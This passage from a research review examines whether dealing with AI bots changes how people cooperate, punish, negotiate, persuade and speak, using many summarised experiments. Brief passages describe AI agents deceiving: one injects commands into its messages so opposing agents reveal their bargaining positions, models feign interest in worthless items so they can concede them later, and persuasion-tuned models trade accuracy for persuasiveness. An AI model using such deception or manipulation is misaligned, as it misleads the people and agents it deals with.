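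The penalty does not appear in every experiment. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), which Karpus later co-wrote, found no significant difference in cooperation between human and AI partners in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Mutzner and colleagues. Talking also seems to increase cooperation with AI. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted before every round with a human partner cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, though this gap had largely closed by the last three games.

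Self-interest could explain much of that cooperation. In each round, two cooperators earned 30 points each, two defectors earned 17 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who responds to any defection by defecting in every later round, constant cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, while constant defection earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The model rarely defected first and punished defection for longer than people did, so participants had good reason to keep cooperating with it. No human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with.

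People played differently with the model. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. About 40% of those players seemed to use it. Among players who chatted equally often with the model, none seemed to use it, and about 40% seemed to cooperate whatever the model did. These estimates are rough because hardly anyone defected, and until a partner defects, someone who always cooperates looks the same as someone playing tit for tat.

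People who let a machine decide for them can also face this penalty. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that players in two-player games became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. A buyer who sends an AI agent to negotiate may therefore be treated more harshly than she would be in person.

None of this amounts to drift, since people can penalize machines without changing how they treat one another. A large penalty might even mean that people keep their dealings with machines separate, which would protect their dealings with people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* similarly argues that verbally abusing an AI assistant hurts no one directly, so it matters mainly if users go on to abuse people. Whether they do is unclear. To find out, researchers have to give people a human partner after the artificial one.

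### One AI player among three people

Mutzner and colleagues did this at the end of an experiment with 236 participants. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 tokens per player in each round. The researchers told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before.

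Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 by the end, a decline typical of such games. Groups with an "AI" contributed on average 0.4 tokens less than groups with a "human". The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more, which excludes an effect as large as five tokens, or 5% of the endowment. The researchers had not preregistered this test. People mostly repeated their earlier contributions and responded to what the rest of the group had contributed.

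Each participant then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner that was presented as another group member and always cooperated. People were more likely to cooperate if they or their groups had contributed more, and this was equally true under both labels.

Participants also rated the social acceptability of different contributions on a four-point scale, giving 1.3 to contributing nothing and 3.2 to contributing half the tokens. They typically believed, correctly, that others contributed about 41 tokens, and that others thought one should contribute about 46. These beliefs roughly correspond to the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's account of norms, and neither differed noticeably between the labels. Participants with an "AI" in the group agreed slightly less that they had adjusted their behaviour to the group's expectations, but this was one of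 several survey questions and the difference may be due to chance.

The bot's strategy made little difference to players' contributions, probably in part because they saw only the group's total and their own earnings. A bot that contributed everything gave each player 37.5 tokens more per round than one that contributed nothing, but players couldn't tell whether the AI or one of the two other people was being generous or mean. They therefore had no individual to reward, resent or imitate.

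The human majority may also have affected the result. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their finding with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), in which participants believed that all their partners were machines and cooperated less than people in human groups. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could both reward and punish.

Every group included a bot, so the comparison tests the effect of calling a player an AI, not the effect of playing with a machine. The comparison is much less precise for the later prisoner's dilemma than for the contributions. With 114 people under one label and 122 under the other, each making a single choice, cooperation rates could differ by up to about 13 percentage points by chance.

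The session took about 17 minutes. Nobody would notice a one-token shift in contributions after such a session, but 30 sessions could shift them by 30 tokens if the effects added up. The effects might instead fade between sessions, and researchers cannot tell which would happen from one session. In the conformity model described earlier, a trade could also look almost unchanged for many rounds before a tactic took over.

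### Ten rounds with a bot, then ten with a person

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a much larger pair of experiments that did find carryover. In these experiments, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. In both cases the partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. Participants then played ten more rounds with another participant.

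The researchers looked at whether people treat others worse after dealing with any bot, perhaps because bots arouse little empathy. They also looked at whether people pass on the behaviour they have just experienced from a bot or a person.

They found both. In the second experiment, having met a bot multiplied the odds that a participant would cooperate with the new partner by 0.74. Having met a tit-for-tat partner rather than one who chose at random multiplied them by 1.93. The effect of a partner's strategy was about the same whether participants believed the partner was a bot or a human, so the two figures can be multiplied together. If someone would cooperate 60% of the time after playing a "human" who chose at random, the estimates imply roughly the following rates early in the second game.

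| First partner | Chose at random | Played tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Described as human | 60% | 74% |
| Described as a bot | 53% | 68% |

People cooperated more after playing with a cooperative bot than after playing with a human who played randomly, but less than after playing with a cooperative human. The benefit of a cooperative first partner disappeared by the fifth round of the new game if that partner had played tit for tat, and by the third if it had always cooperated. Participants whose first partner had always defected initially cooperated about as much as those whose partner had played randomly, but they were cooperating less by the fourth round.

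The effect of having met a bot was larger in the first experiment (an odds ratio of 0.48), but that experiment had two weaknesses, which the second corrected. The researchers had paired people who had just had the same experience, which could have reinforced its effects. Participants who had met a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real. When the researchers paired people at random in the second experiment, suspicion no longer differed on average, and the effect was smaller but remained.

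In the second experiment, people who expected to play a bot reported less empathy for it before the first round. Adjusting for empathy changed the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so low empathy may explain part of the carryover. The researchers also controlled for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game, so their estimates exclude any carryover that works purely through the habit of cooperating or defecting. The total effect could therefore be larger.

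There is good evidence that a few minutes with a bot can change how people treat the next person they meet. But the game with that person started immediately and had the same rules, so participants could easily have treated it as a continuation of the game with the bot. The bots could not talk, and the researchers did not ask whether participants' beliefs about proper behaviour had changed.

### Harsher ratings and emails

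Two other research teams found carryover after conversations with a language model. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to invent a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always GPT-4, but was described either as an AI or as another participant called Alex. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by somebody else.

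Those who had worked with an "AI" rated that caption about 0.24 standard deviations lower in the first experiment. The result was nearly the same in the second, even when participants knew that the writer would never see the rating. They had been more demanding and less warm towards the "AI", although they were about equally polite to both partners. The researchers checked two other explanations. A separate group found the captions from both conditions equally funny, and participants were no more likely to suspect that the final caption came from a bot. Judging a joke more severely is a mild form of harshness, and the researchers did not test how long the effect lasted.

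Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, studied people who supervise others at work. They told some to blame and shame ChatGPT for its answers, and others to praise it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Each participant then had five minutes to answer an email from an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose scored 151 replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion and 2.08 for hostility, compared with 1.38 and 1.21 for people who had praised it.

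These differences are sizeable, but their cause is unclear. The paper reports no difference between either group and the neutral one, so blame may have hardened people, praise may have softened them, or both. The participants had also followed instructions to be harsh or kind, which may have suggested to them how to behave in the next task. Nobody in the experiment blamed or praised a person, and ten minutes of scolding a human assistant might have had the same effect as scolding an AI.

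These researchers all measured behaviour immediately, but Treiman and colleagues (2024) also tested players in a later session. They told some players of the ultimatum game that their responses would train an AI system, and these players rejected unfair offers more often, at a cost to themselves. They still did so in the later session, although they knew that their choices no longer trained anything. This is rare evidence that a change in fairness can outlast contact with AI. However, the change came from the players' own efforts to set the AI a good example, not from copying a machine.

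### Bots and robots within groups

A machine can also change how people treat one another while it is present. In network experiments by Shirado and Christakis, a single program that rearranged who was connected to whom increased cooperation across a whole group. Yasseri and colleagues cite work by Traeger and colleagues (2020) in which a socially expressive robot improved conversation among its human teammates. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which an AI system changed team members' shared language, what they paid attention to and how close they felt.

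Such effects could disappear if the machine were removed. For example, the program in the network experiments worked by giving cooperators better neighbours, and people might go back to defecting if their neighbours changed again. A firm that wanted cooperative staff might be satisfied as long as it kept the program running, but the staff would not have acquired a new norm.

*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, the donation study described earlier, was a pilot with only 29 people. Each participant stated how much of their pay they would give to Save the Children, talked with a group of five chatbots, and answered again. When the chatbots resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, the average amount rose from $0.23 to $1.04. With dissimilar chatbots it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, an increase that could be due to chance. Several participants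 said they had felt pressured to donate because everyone else was doing so.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without encountering the chatbots, so some of the increase may have come from thinking about the charity for longer. The researchers also did not test whether people gave more the next day or urged their friends to donate.

People who don't know that a machine is present may draw wrong conclusions about one another. In three experiments with 975 people, Jiang (2025) found that bots were more generous and cooperative than human players, but when the bots' identity was hidden, people attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and the humans' behaviour to bots. This could shift the expectations behind a norm, because someone who mistakes generous bots for people may come to think that people are more generous than they are. Selfish bots could have the opposite effect. When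 people knew which players were bots, they were at first less willing to choose bots as partners, but gradually learned that the bots treated them better.

### A field experiment on Reddit

Participants in laboratory experiments focus on one partner, which people rarely do online. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small kindness from a bot would change behaviour on Reddit. They chose 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and randomly assigned them to nine groups. In eight groups, the writer received a $1 award from an account that looked either human or automated, with a short message that praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The ninth group received nothing.

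The researchers compared each user's activity in the next 12 hours with their activity in the week before. The awards did not make people write more and hardly changed the tone or content of their writing, but recipients sent more thank-you messages to the human account than to the bot.

Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire, because recipients made fewer contributions (*p* = 0.027) and wrote less in total (*p* = 0.009) than users who got nothing. But the researchers reported uncorrected figures, although they had planned to correct for the number of tests. Comparing human with bot accounts, one message with another, and each award with no award takes 24 tests for every measure of behaviour. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would look significant by chance. With the planned correction, the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002, and both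 values above are higher. The researchers say that a small benefit from moral praise by the human account also disappears under stricter tests.

An earlier experiment on Reddit found that awards increased users' effort. That experiment used anonymous awards and larger groups, and it took place before Reddit replaced its award system, so users may now value awards less. Some recipients in the later experiment may also not have noticed their awards. The later result makes it doubtful that trivial gestures from bots change online manners, but it offers little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day.

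### Punishing selfishness after AI advice

Norms also depend on what happens to people who break them. If "the AI told me to" became an accepted excuse, a norm could weaken even among people who never use AI. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether AI advice works as an excuse, using real money, in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Some participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to an environmental charity. Before choosing, they received advice from a person, advice from GPT-4, or no advice. Another 633 people then learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and what they had chosen. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

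| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous, from AI | 6.03 |

Evaluators punished selfish choices about a fifth less when the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more when the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from AI made no detectable difference to punishment, although evaluators held people somewhat more responsible for a selfish choice when it did. These results may partly reflect a general dislike of people who ignore advice, since evaluators also punished generous choices slightly more when the advice had been selfish. But following advice reduced punishment much more for selfish choices than for generous ones.

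AI advice is therefore about as good an excuse as human advice, at least when evaluators know only whether the advice was selfish or generous. Selfish advice may, however, be easier to get from an AI. Someone looking for permission to be selfish may have to ask several friends, but can rephrase a question to a chatbot until it gives the answer they want. If evaluators knew this, they might stop accepting AI advice as an excuse.

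Contact with an AI system may make people less willing to enforce fairness. Harrell and Traeger describe an earlier experiment in which participants who had encountered an unfair algorithm in a dictator game were later less willing to punish an unfair person. No participants encountered a fair algorithm, so it is unclear whether the unfairness or the algorithm itself was responsible.

It is also unsettled whether people owe anything to machines. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi and colleagues studied whether people who share money, or who punish those who don't, earn the trust of others. They found evidence that making the consensus behind such a norm clear can increase this trust when bots are involved. If people came to agree that machines should be treated fairly, the machine penalty might shrink, because people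 who exploited a bot could lose the trust of others.

### Which designs find carryover

| Experiment | Contact with AI | Later behaviour towards people | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell and Traeger | ten rounds with one partner | ten rounds with a new partner, at once | yes |
| Tey and colleagues | a short creative task with one partner | rating another person's work, at once | yes, small |
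| Bernays and colleagues | praising or blaming ChatGPT on instruction | an email to an imaginary subordinate, soon afterwards | yes, between blame and praise |
| Mutzner and colleagues | ten rounds in a group, with only totals visible | one choice with a supposed group member, at once | none detected |
| Oda and colleagues | one award with a short message | ordinary activity over 12 hours | almost none |

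Researchers have found that behavior carries over from AI to people when participants dealt with a single identifiable partner and then did something similar with a person straight away. They have not found this effect when the AI was one anonymous member of a group or made a single small gesture. The driving experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since the pairs shared the road with steering assistance and then faced the same situation without it.

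The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to. In the example above, having met a bot reduced cooperation by about seven percentage points. The prisoner's dilemma at the end of the public goods experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size, and the effect is probably weaker when the AI is only one of three other players. Still, the public goods experiment shows that people don't automatically cooperate less when one member of their group is an AI.

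Most of the positive results concern how cooperative or harsh people are within minutes of exposure, so a passing mood could explain them. Only the public goods experiment included both a later choice involving another person and questions about what people do and ought to do, and neither the choices nor the answers changed. The experiments that found carryover did not include those questions, so their results cannot show whether any norm changed.

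## Studies of negotiation and persuasion

Most experiments on AI in negotiation and persuasion measure the system's performance, such as how often it reaches a deal, what price it gets or how many people it persuades. Far fewer measure what people learn from it. A system's skill at bargaining doesn't determine how much it changes the habits of people who practise with it.

### How well AI agents bargain

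For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, all of which ran on the same small OpenAI model. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In one scenario they haggled over the price of a chair. In the others they negotiated a lease or a job offer, where both sides could gain by giving way on different issues.

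The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more overall in the lease and job negotiations. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warmer agents got less and more dominant agents got more.

Two successful tactics were unique to AI. The agent that claimed the most value made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions by putting commands in its messages. It then pressed them with a question from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, "How am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. Before bargaining, the agent with the best overall results wrote a long analysis of its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal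 in 81% of its negotiations.

Neither tactic gives people a new way to negotiate with one another. A human seller would ignore the first, a command to disclose her lowest price, and the second automates what negotiation teachers have recommended for decades. The entrants may have learned something about bargaining while they revised their instructions, but the researchers did not compare how the entrants dealt with other people before and after the competition.

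People may be unable to imitate some of what AI agents do. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, note that an agent can be very warm and very dominant at once. Many theories of negotiation recommend this combination, but few people achieve it, and those who do find it hard to sustain. An agent can also stay friendly towards a hostile opponent and begin its next negotiation unaffected by the last.

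Agents can also match people's results while bargaining differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain from a trade at a price in between. With three colours of chip, groups of people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, whereas GPT-4o's accepted offers gave an average of about 1.8 chips for each one requested. A program written specially for the game drove harder bargains, and other players often refused its offers, but groups of these programs achieved 80% of the possible joint gain.

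The 216 human participants each played two games. Their groups did slightly better in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had played only with other people, so this comparison did not test learning from AI. The result is mainly useful as a baseline, because it suggests that one game's practice adds little.

Qian and colleagues suggest that people might bargain more aggressively once they recognise that an AI agent is a soft opponent, and that repeated dealings with greedy agents might undermine norms of fairness. The experiment tests neither idea, and only the second concerns how people treat each other. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less generous.

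### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used the same chip game to compare three ways of helping a negotiator. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player. The 243 participants played in groups of three, with one game for each kind of help, and could ignore the help on any turn.

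Asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest chose none of them. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's earnings above those of all-human groups in the earlier experiment, and that result was uncertain after correcting for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10).

The experiment tested how people use help, but nobody played an unaided game afterwards, so it cannot show which role improves a person's own skill. The coach looks the most promising in principle because players had to think of a move first, much as participants in the network experiment had to try each puzzle alone. But only 30.5% of players changed an offer after coaching, and players kept their original decision to accept or reject a trade 96% of the time. Players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged in 70.6% of cases,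 which they could do without understanding it. Players with a delegate could read its reasons but did not have to.

The AI system favoured larger trades, of about 12 or 13 chips. When players made their own proposals, they traded about ten, much like people who had never had AI help. This suggests that they did not adopt the system's bolder style during the games. The researchers also detected no improvement from the first game to the third.

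In games with delegates, however, the trades that people proposed themselves produced 13% to 16% more joint gain than in the other games. Players might have copied good offers from other players' delegates without knowing that an AI had made them. But almost as many accepted offers came from AI in the games with advisers, where players' own proposals were no better than usual. Players also chose when to use the delegate, so those who kept proposing trades themselves may have been better at the game.

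### Bargaining after practice with AI

A test of learning has to take the help away. *ACE* does this in an experiment with a coach built on GPT-4 and designed with experienced negotiation instructors. *ACE* (2024) gives exact rules for several tactics, including the opening offer. If the seller has already named a price *S* and the buyer hopes to pay *T*, the buyer's first offer *O* is ambitious enough when

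(*S* + *O*)/2 ≤ *T*

A buyer who wants a £10,000 lathe for £9,200 should open at £8,400 or less, so that splitting the difference still meets her target. If she speaks first, she should offer no more than 90% of her target, or £8,280.

In the main experiment, 374 people negotiated twice as buyers, first for a used car and then for a summer sublet. After the first negotiation, one group got feedback from the coach, another got feedback from a simpler AI method and a third got none. Nobody had help in the second negotiation.

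| Feedback after the first negotiation | Average price agreed in the second |
|---|---|
| The new coach | $7,528 |
| Simpler AI method | $7,751 |
| None | $7,827 |

Coached buyers paid about 4% less than those without feedback, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. A simpler method that had improved language models' bargaining in earlier research did not measurably help people.

The coached buyers learned more from the AI than how to haggle over a car, since the second negotiation was about something new. But the experiment doesn't show that what they learned carries over to negotiating with people, because the seller was a chatbot both times. The developers acknowledge that language models tend to be agreeable and don't bargain hard, so an opening offer that works on one might annoy a human landlord.

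*Rehearsal* (2023) reports a smaller experiment that did test carryover. Forty people watched a four-minute video on resolving conflicts and could consult a written summary. Half also practised by arguing with opponents simulated by GPT-4. Each participant then had an online conversation with a researcher, who acted out a new dispute without knowing whether the participant had practised. Each side took ten turns. Participants had no help and knew they were talking to a person.

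| Average uses per conversation | Video and summary only | With AI practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing the interests behind the dispute | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and other uses of power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rights or rules | 0.5 | almost 0 |

People who had practised with AI behaved quite differently towards a person a few minutes later. The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. The reductions in threats and in appeals to rights would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the eight kinds of move the researchers tested. The researcher in the final conversation also planned to yield to repeated cooperation and answer threats with threats, which would have encouraged anyone who began cooperatively to continue.

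The control group had nobody to practise with, so any kind of practice, including with a human partner, might have helped as much. The cooperative moves came from an established theory of conflict, and the AI system only gave people a chance to rehearse them. Some participants who had practised were unwilling to use what they had learned. One explained that the other person had been rude: "I did not want them to get their way."

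The developers also found that a language model with ordinary instructions made a poor opponent because it gave in too quickly, even to users who offered nothing. They had to add steps that made its response depend on how the user behaved. Someone who practises with an ordinary chatbot might therefore wrongly learn that threats work.

Another design can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the advice it gives. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compares three ways of preparing to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off: an AI coach based on negotiation theory, ordinary ChatGPT, and a handbook with the same theory. If the handbook worked as well as the coach, the AI system would have added little. *Not My Truce* (2026) notes that studies of such coaches mostly measure their average effect, and examines how the results depend on personality. Differences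 between learners also matter for how a tactic spreads, because a few keen learners could pass it on to many colleagues even if the average learner soon forgot it.

People may also pick up a harsher approach without being coached. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), participants programmed an agent to negotiate with another person on their behalf, for a chance to earn real money. They decided, for example, whether it should lie or manipulate emotions. They then negotiated with what they thought was someone else's agent and could revise their instructions. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate.

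A single encounter with a machine can change which tactics people endorse. However, the participants gave orders to an agent, and might have been more honest if they had negotiated in person. Mell and colleagues offer three explanations for why bad experiences make people more accepting of deception. People may discover new tactics, retaliate, or come to expect bad behaviour from negotiators in general. Only the last would directly weaken a norm of honesty, because it changes what people expect of others.

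Negotiators can also become tougher when no AI is involved. Urmi and Baten (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, designed a test for future AI coaches and tried it on 50 pairs of people without a coach. One person in each pair played an employer's representative and the other a job candidate. Halfway through six rounds of online chat, one of them privately received a better fallback if they reached no deal. The share of behaviour that was hard, positional bargaining then rose by ten percentage points. People who shifted more towards hard bargaining felt less rapport, even after accounting for the deal they got.

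Urmi and Baten describe this as drift towards harder tactics, but it happened within one negotiation, so it is not drift in a population. Every pair received the news at the same point, so the approaching end of the talks may also have contributed. Researchers who compared people's bargaining before and after they met an AI agent could easily mistake a change like this for the agent's influence.

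### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy lies between Go and real bargaining, because it has a visible score but players win by talking. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once, and no promise is binding. Meta's program Cicero has played it successfully against people.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 Diplomacy games between people. The labels cover eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance. The researchers first compared several models' labels with those of three experts on 128 messages. Agreement was good for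 apologies and compliments but weaker for personal thoughts.

They then had language models reply to human messages from 1,000 points in these games. For people and for each model, they calculated how often each tactic appeared per sentence, which gives a profile of eight numbers. If *h*ᵢ is the human rate for tactic *i* and *m*ᵢ is the model's rate, the distance between the profiles is

√Σ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²

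The models' profiles differed substantially from the human players' at first, but became more like them when the researchers trained the models on messages from successful human players. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether people become more like the machine, by keeping its profile fixed and tracking how the players' profiles change.

Suppose players offer reassurance at a rate of 0.10 per sentence and reasoning at 0.30, while a bot's rates are 0.30 and 0.40. The Euclidean distance between them is √(0.20² + 0.10²), or about 0.22. If the players' rates rise to 0.20 and 0.35 after many games with the bot, the distance falls to about 0.11. The researchers' other measure, cosine distance, compares only the mix of tactics, so it would not change if players doubled their use of every tactic.

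The distance could shrink without players copying the bot. Li and colleagues found that winners used these tactics more than losers did, so players might move towards a talkative bot because they were getting better at the game. A comparison group that never met the bot would help to rule this out. The labels also come from a scheme for describing human conversation, so a technique that only machines used would have no label of its own.

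Li and colleagues did not follow players over time, and their results are not evidence that anyone has copied a bot. A player's recollection of picking up a habit from Cicero would be an anecdote about one person, like Magnus Carlsen's remark about AlphaZero.

### Persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The models were more persuasive when their training or instructions led them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

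These experiments measured the opinions of the people the chatbots tried to persuade. Someone can change their mind about a tax without adopting the chatbot's way of arguing, so the results are not evidence that people go on to use many factual claims themselves. Researchers could test this by asking the same participants to persuade another person, then comparing how many factual claims they make with how many are made by people who had not talked to a chatbot.

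People may imitate a chatbot's methods of persuasion less than participants imitated demonstrators in the network puzzle. Those participants chose a demonstrator because they could see its high score, whereas a person arguing with a chatbot sees only how the argument affects them. If the argument succeeds, they may remember the conclusion and forget how the chatbot reached it. Even if they notice the method, they may be unable to produce a dozen relevant facts in a live conversation.

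### False deadlines, extreme demands and floods of claims

The network experiment suggested that a machine's discovery lasts among people if they are unlikely to find it on their own, can learn it, and can see that it works. Most aggressive or deceptive tactics don't meet the first condition, because people are likely to find them without a machine.

| Tactic | Hard for people to find alone? | Can people learn it? | Can they see that it works? |
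|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline | no | easily | partly: a quick sale may have other causes |
| Extreme opening demand | no | easily | partly: the price is visible, but resentment may not be |
| Flood of factual claims | no, but hard to produce at speed | partly, and more easily with a chatbot's help | rarely: listeners may not reveal a change of mind |
| Commands that exploit an AI agent | probably, for most people | yes, but useless against people | yes, if the agent reveals its position |

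Sellers lied about having rival buyers long before computers existed, and people break deals without learning to do so from AI. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a conquest game with negotiation in which people followed through on 65% of their deals and the standard AI agents on 70%.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), language models trained to pursue a good result sometimes bargained for a worthless item as if it had value, so that they could "concede" it later. This fits the prediction that systems rewarded for results will find tactics by trial and error, although human negotiators already knew this tactic.

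None of the first three tactics in the table would therefore count as AI-originated, but AI systems could still cause drift by making them more common. A chatbot might recommend an extreme opening offer to thousands of people who would otherwise have made a modest one. It could also make a flood of claims easy to produce, since someone who knows little about a subject can ask for 20 arguments and paste them into a message. That person has delegated the work, though, and may still argue the same way as before when speaking to a friend.

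### Whether these tactics would spread

Deceptive tactics may spread because they are easy to copy. A false deadline takes one sentence, and whoever uses it successfully keeps the gain. In the sublet experiment, buyers got better prices after one round of feedback, and people became more accepting of lies after facing just one tough opponent. The norm against deception may also be weak. Mell and colleagues note that some professional negotiators and ethicists regard deception as acceptable and expected. People who share that view could adopt a deceptive tactic as they would any other tactic that works.

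It is harder to tell whether such a tactic works. In the sublet experiment, coached buyers saved about $300, while prices within a group typically varied by about $550. A buyer whose results varied that much from deal to deal would need about 27 deals with the new tactics and 27 without them before the average saving was twice its standard error. At one deal a month, that would take four and a half years. Real purchases differ far more than repeated negotiations over the same sublet, so she might need even longer. Most negotiators will instead judge a tactic by a few memorable successes, its reputation or a respected colleague's opinion.

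Hard tactics can also lose a negotiator deals and goodwill. In *Deal or No Deal?*, people were more likely to walk away from the models that bargained harder, even though walking away earned them nothing. Training had not prepared the models for this because the simulated partner they trained with gave in to repeated demands more readily than people did. A tactic that an AI agent has developed against other AI agents may fail against people for the same reason.

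Opponents can learn too. Suppose a false deadline earns a seller an extra £200 if the buyer believes it, but costs a sale worth £1,000 in profit if the buyer does not and walks away. If a share *q* of buyers walk away, the deadline pays only when

200(1 − *q*) > 1,000*q*

or when *q* is less than one-sixth. If chatbots taught many sellers to invent deadlines, buyers would become suspicious and *q* would rise. Chatbots could also warn buyers about the trick. The tactic would then become less profitable as it spread, like frequent bluffing in poker, and might settle at a modest level without taking over. Honest sellers would suffer as well, because buyers would stop believing real deadlines.

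Finally, people may leave the bargaining to machines and learn nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Walmart began using an automated system from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. Walmart can benefit from the system's tactics without its buyers learning them. The suppliers' employees have more reason to study those tactics, since they negotiate against the system and may later bargain with other customers in person.

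## Speech, writing and relationships in everyday chatbot use

Far more people ask chatbots for information, advice or company than bargain with AI systems. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Many used it only occasionally. About 20% of those in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have a significant emotional or social involvement with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

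Everyday chatbot use exposes people to AI for much longer than a laboratory session, but people choose how much they use it. Heavy users may have differed from light users before they started, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show what the chatbot changed. To address this, researchers mainly either look for an abrupt change in long-term data after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or randomly assign who uses a chatbot and for how long.

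### Words that ChatGPT favours

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for these words in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) and greatly expanded the study in 2026.

To choose the words, they asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify texts that people had written, mainly scientific abstracts. They then compared the share of edited texts that contained a word, *a*, with the share of original texts that contained it, *h*. Each word's score is

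score = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)]

A word that appears in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts but 50 of every 1,000 edited ones scores about 4. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, and "boast" and "meticulous" were near the top.

Yakura and colleagues searched for these words in speech because a written text may show only what a chatbot wrote. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that after ChatGPT appeared, "recommendation system" became four times as common in students' essays for an online course, while "recommender system" fell to 15% of its earlier level. The students may have changed their own vocabulary, or they may have pasted in a chatbot's text. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more common both in abstracts and in talks at machine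 learning conferences. But speakers often prepare talks in writing and may use a chatbot to do it, whereas in unscripted conversation they have to find their own words.

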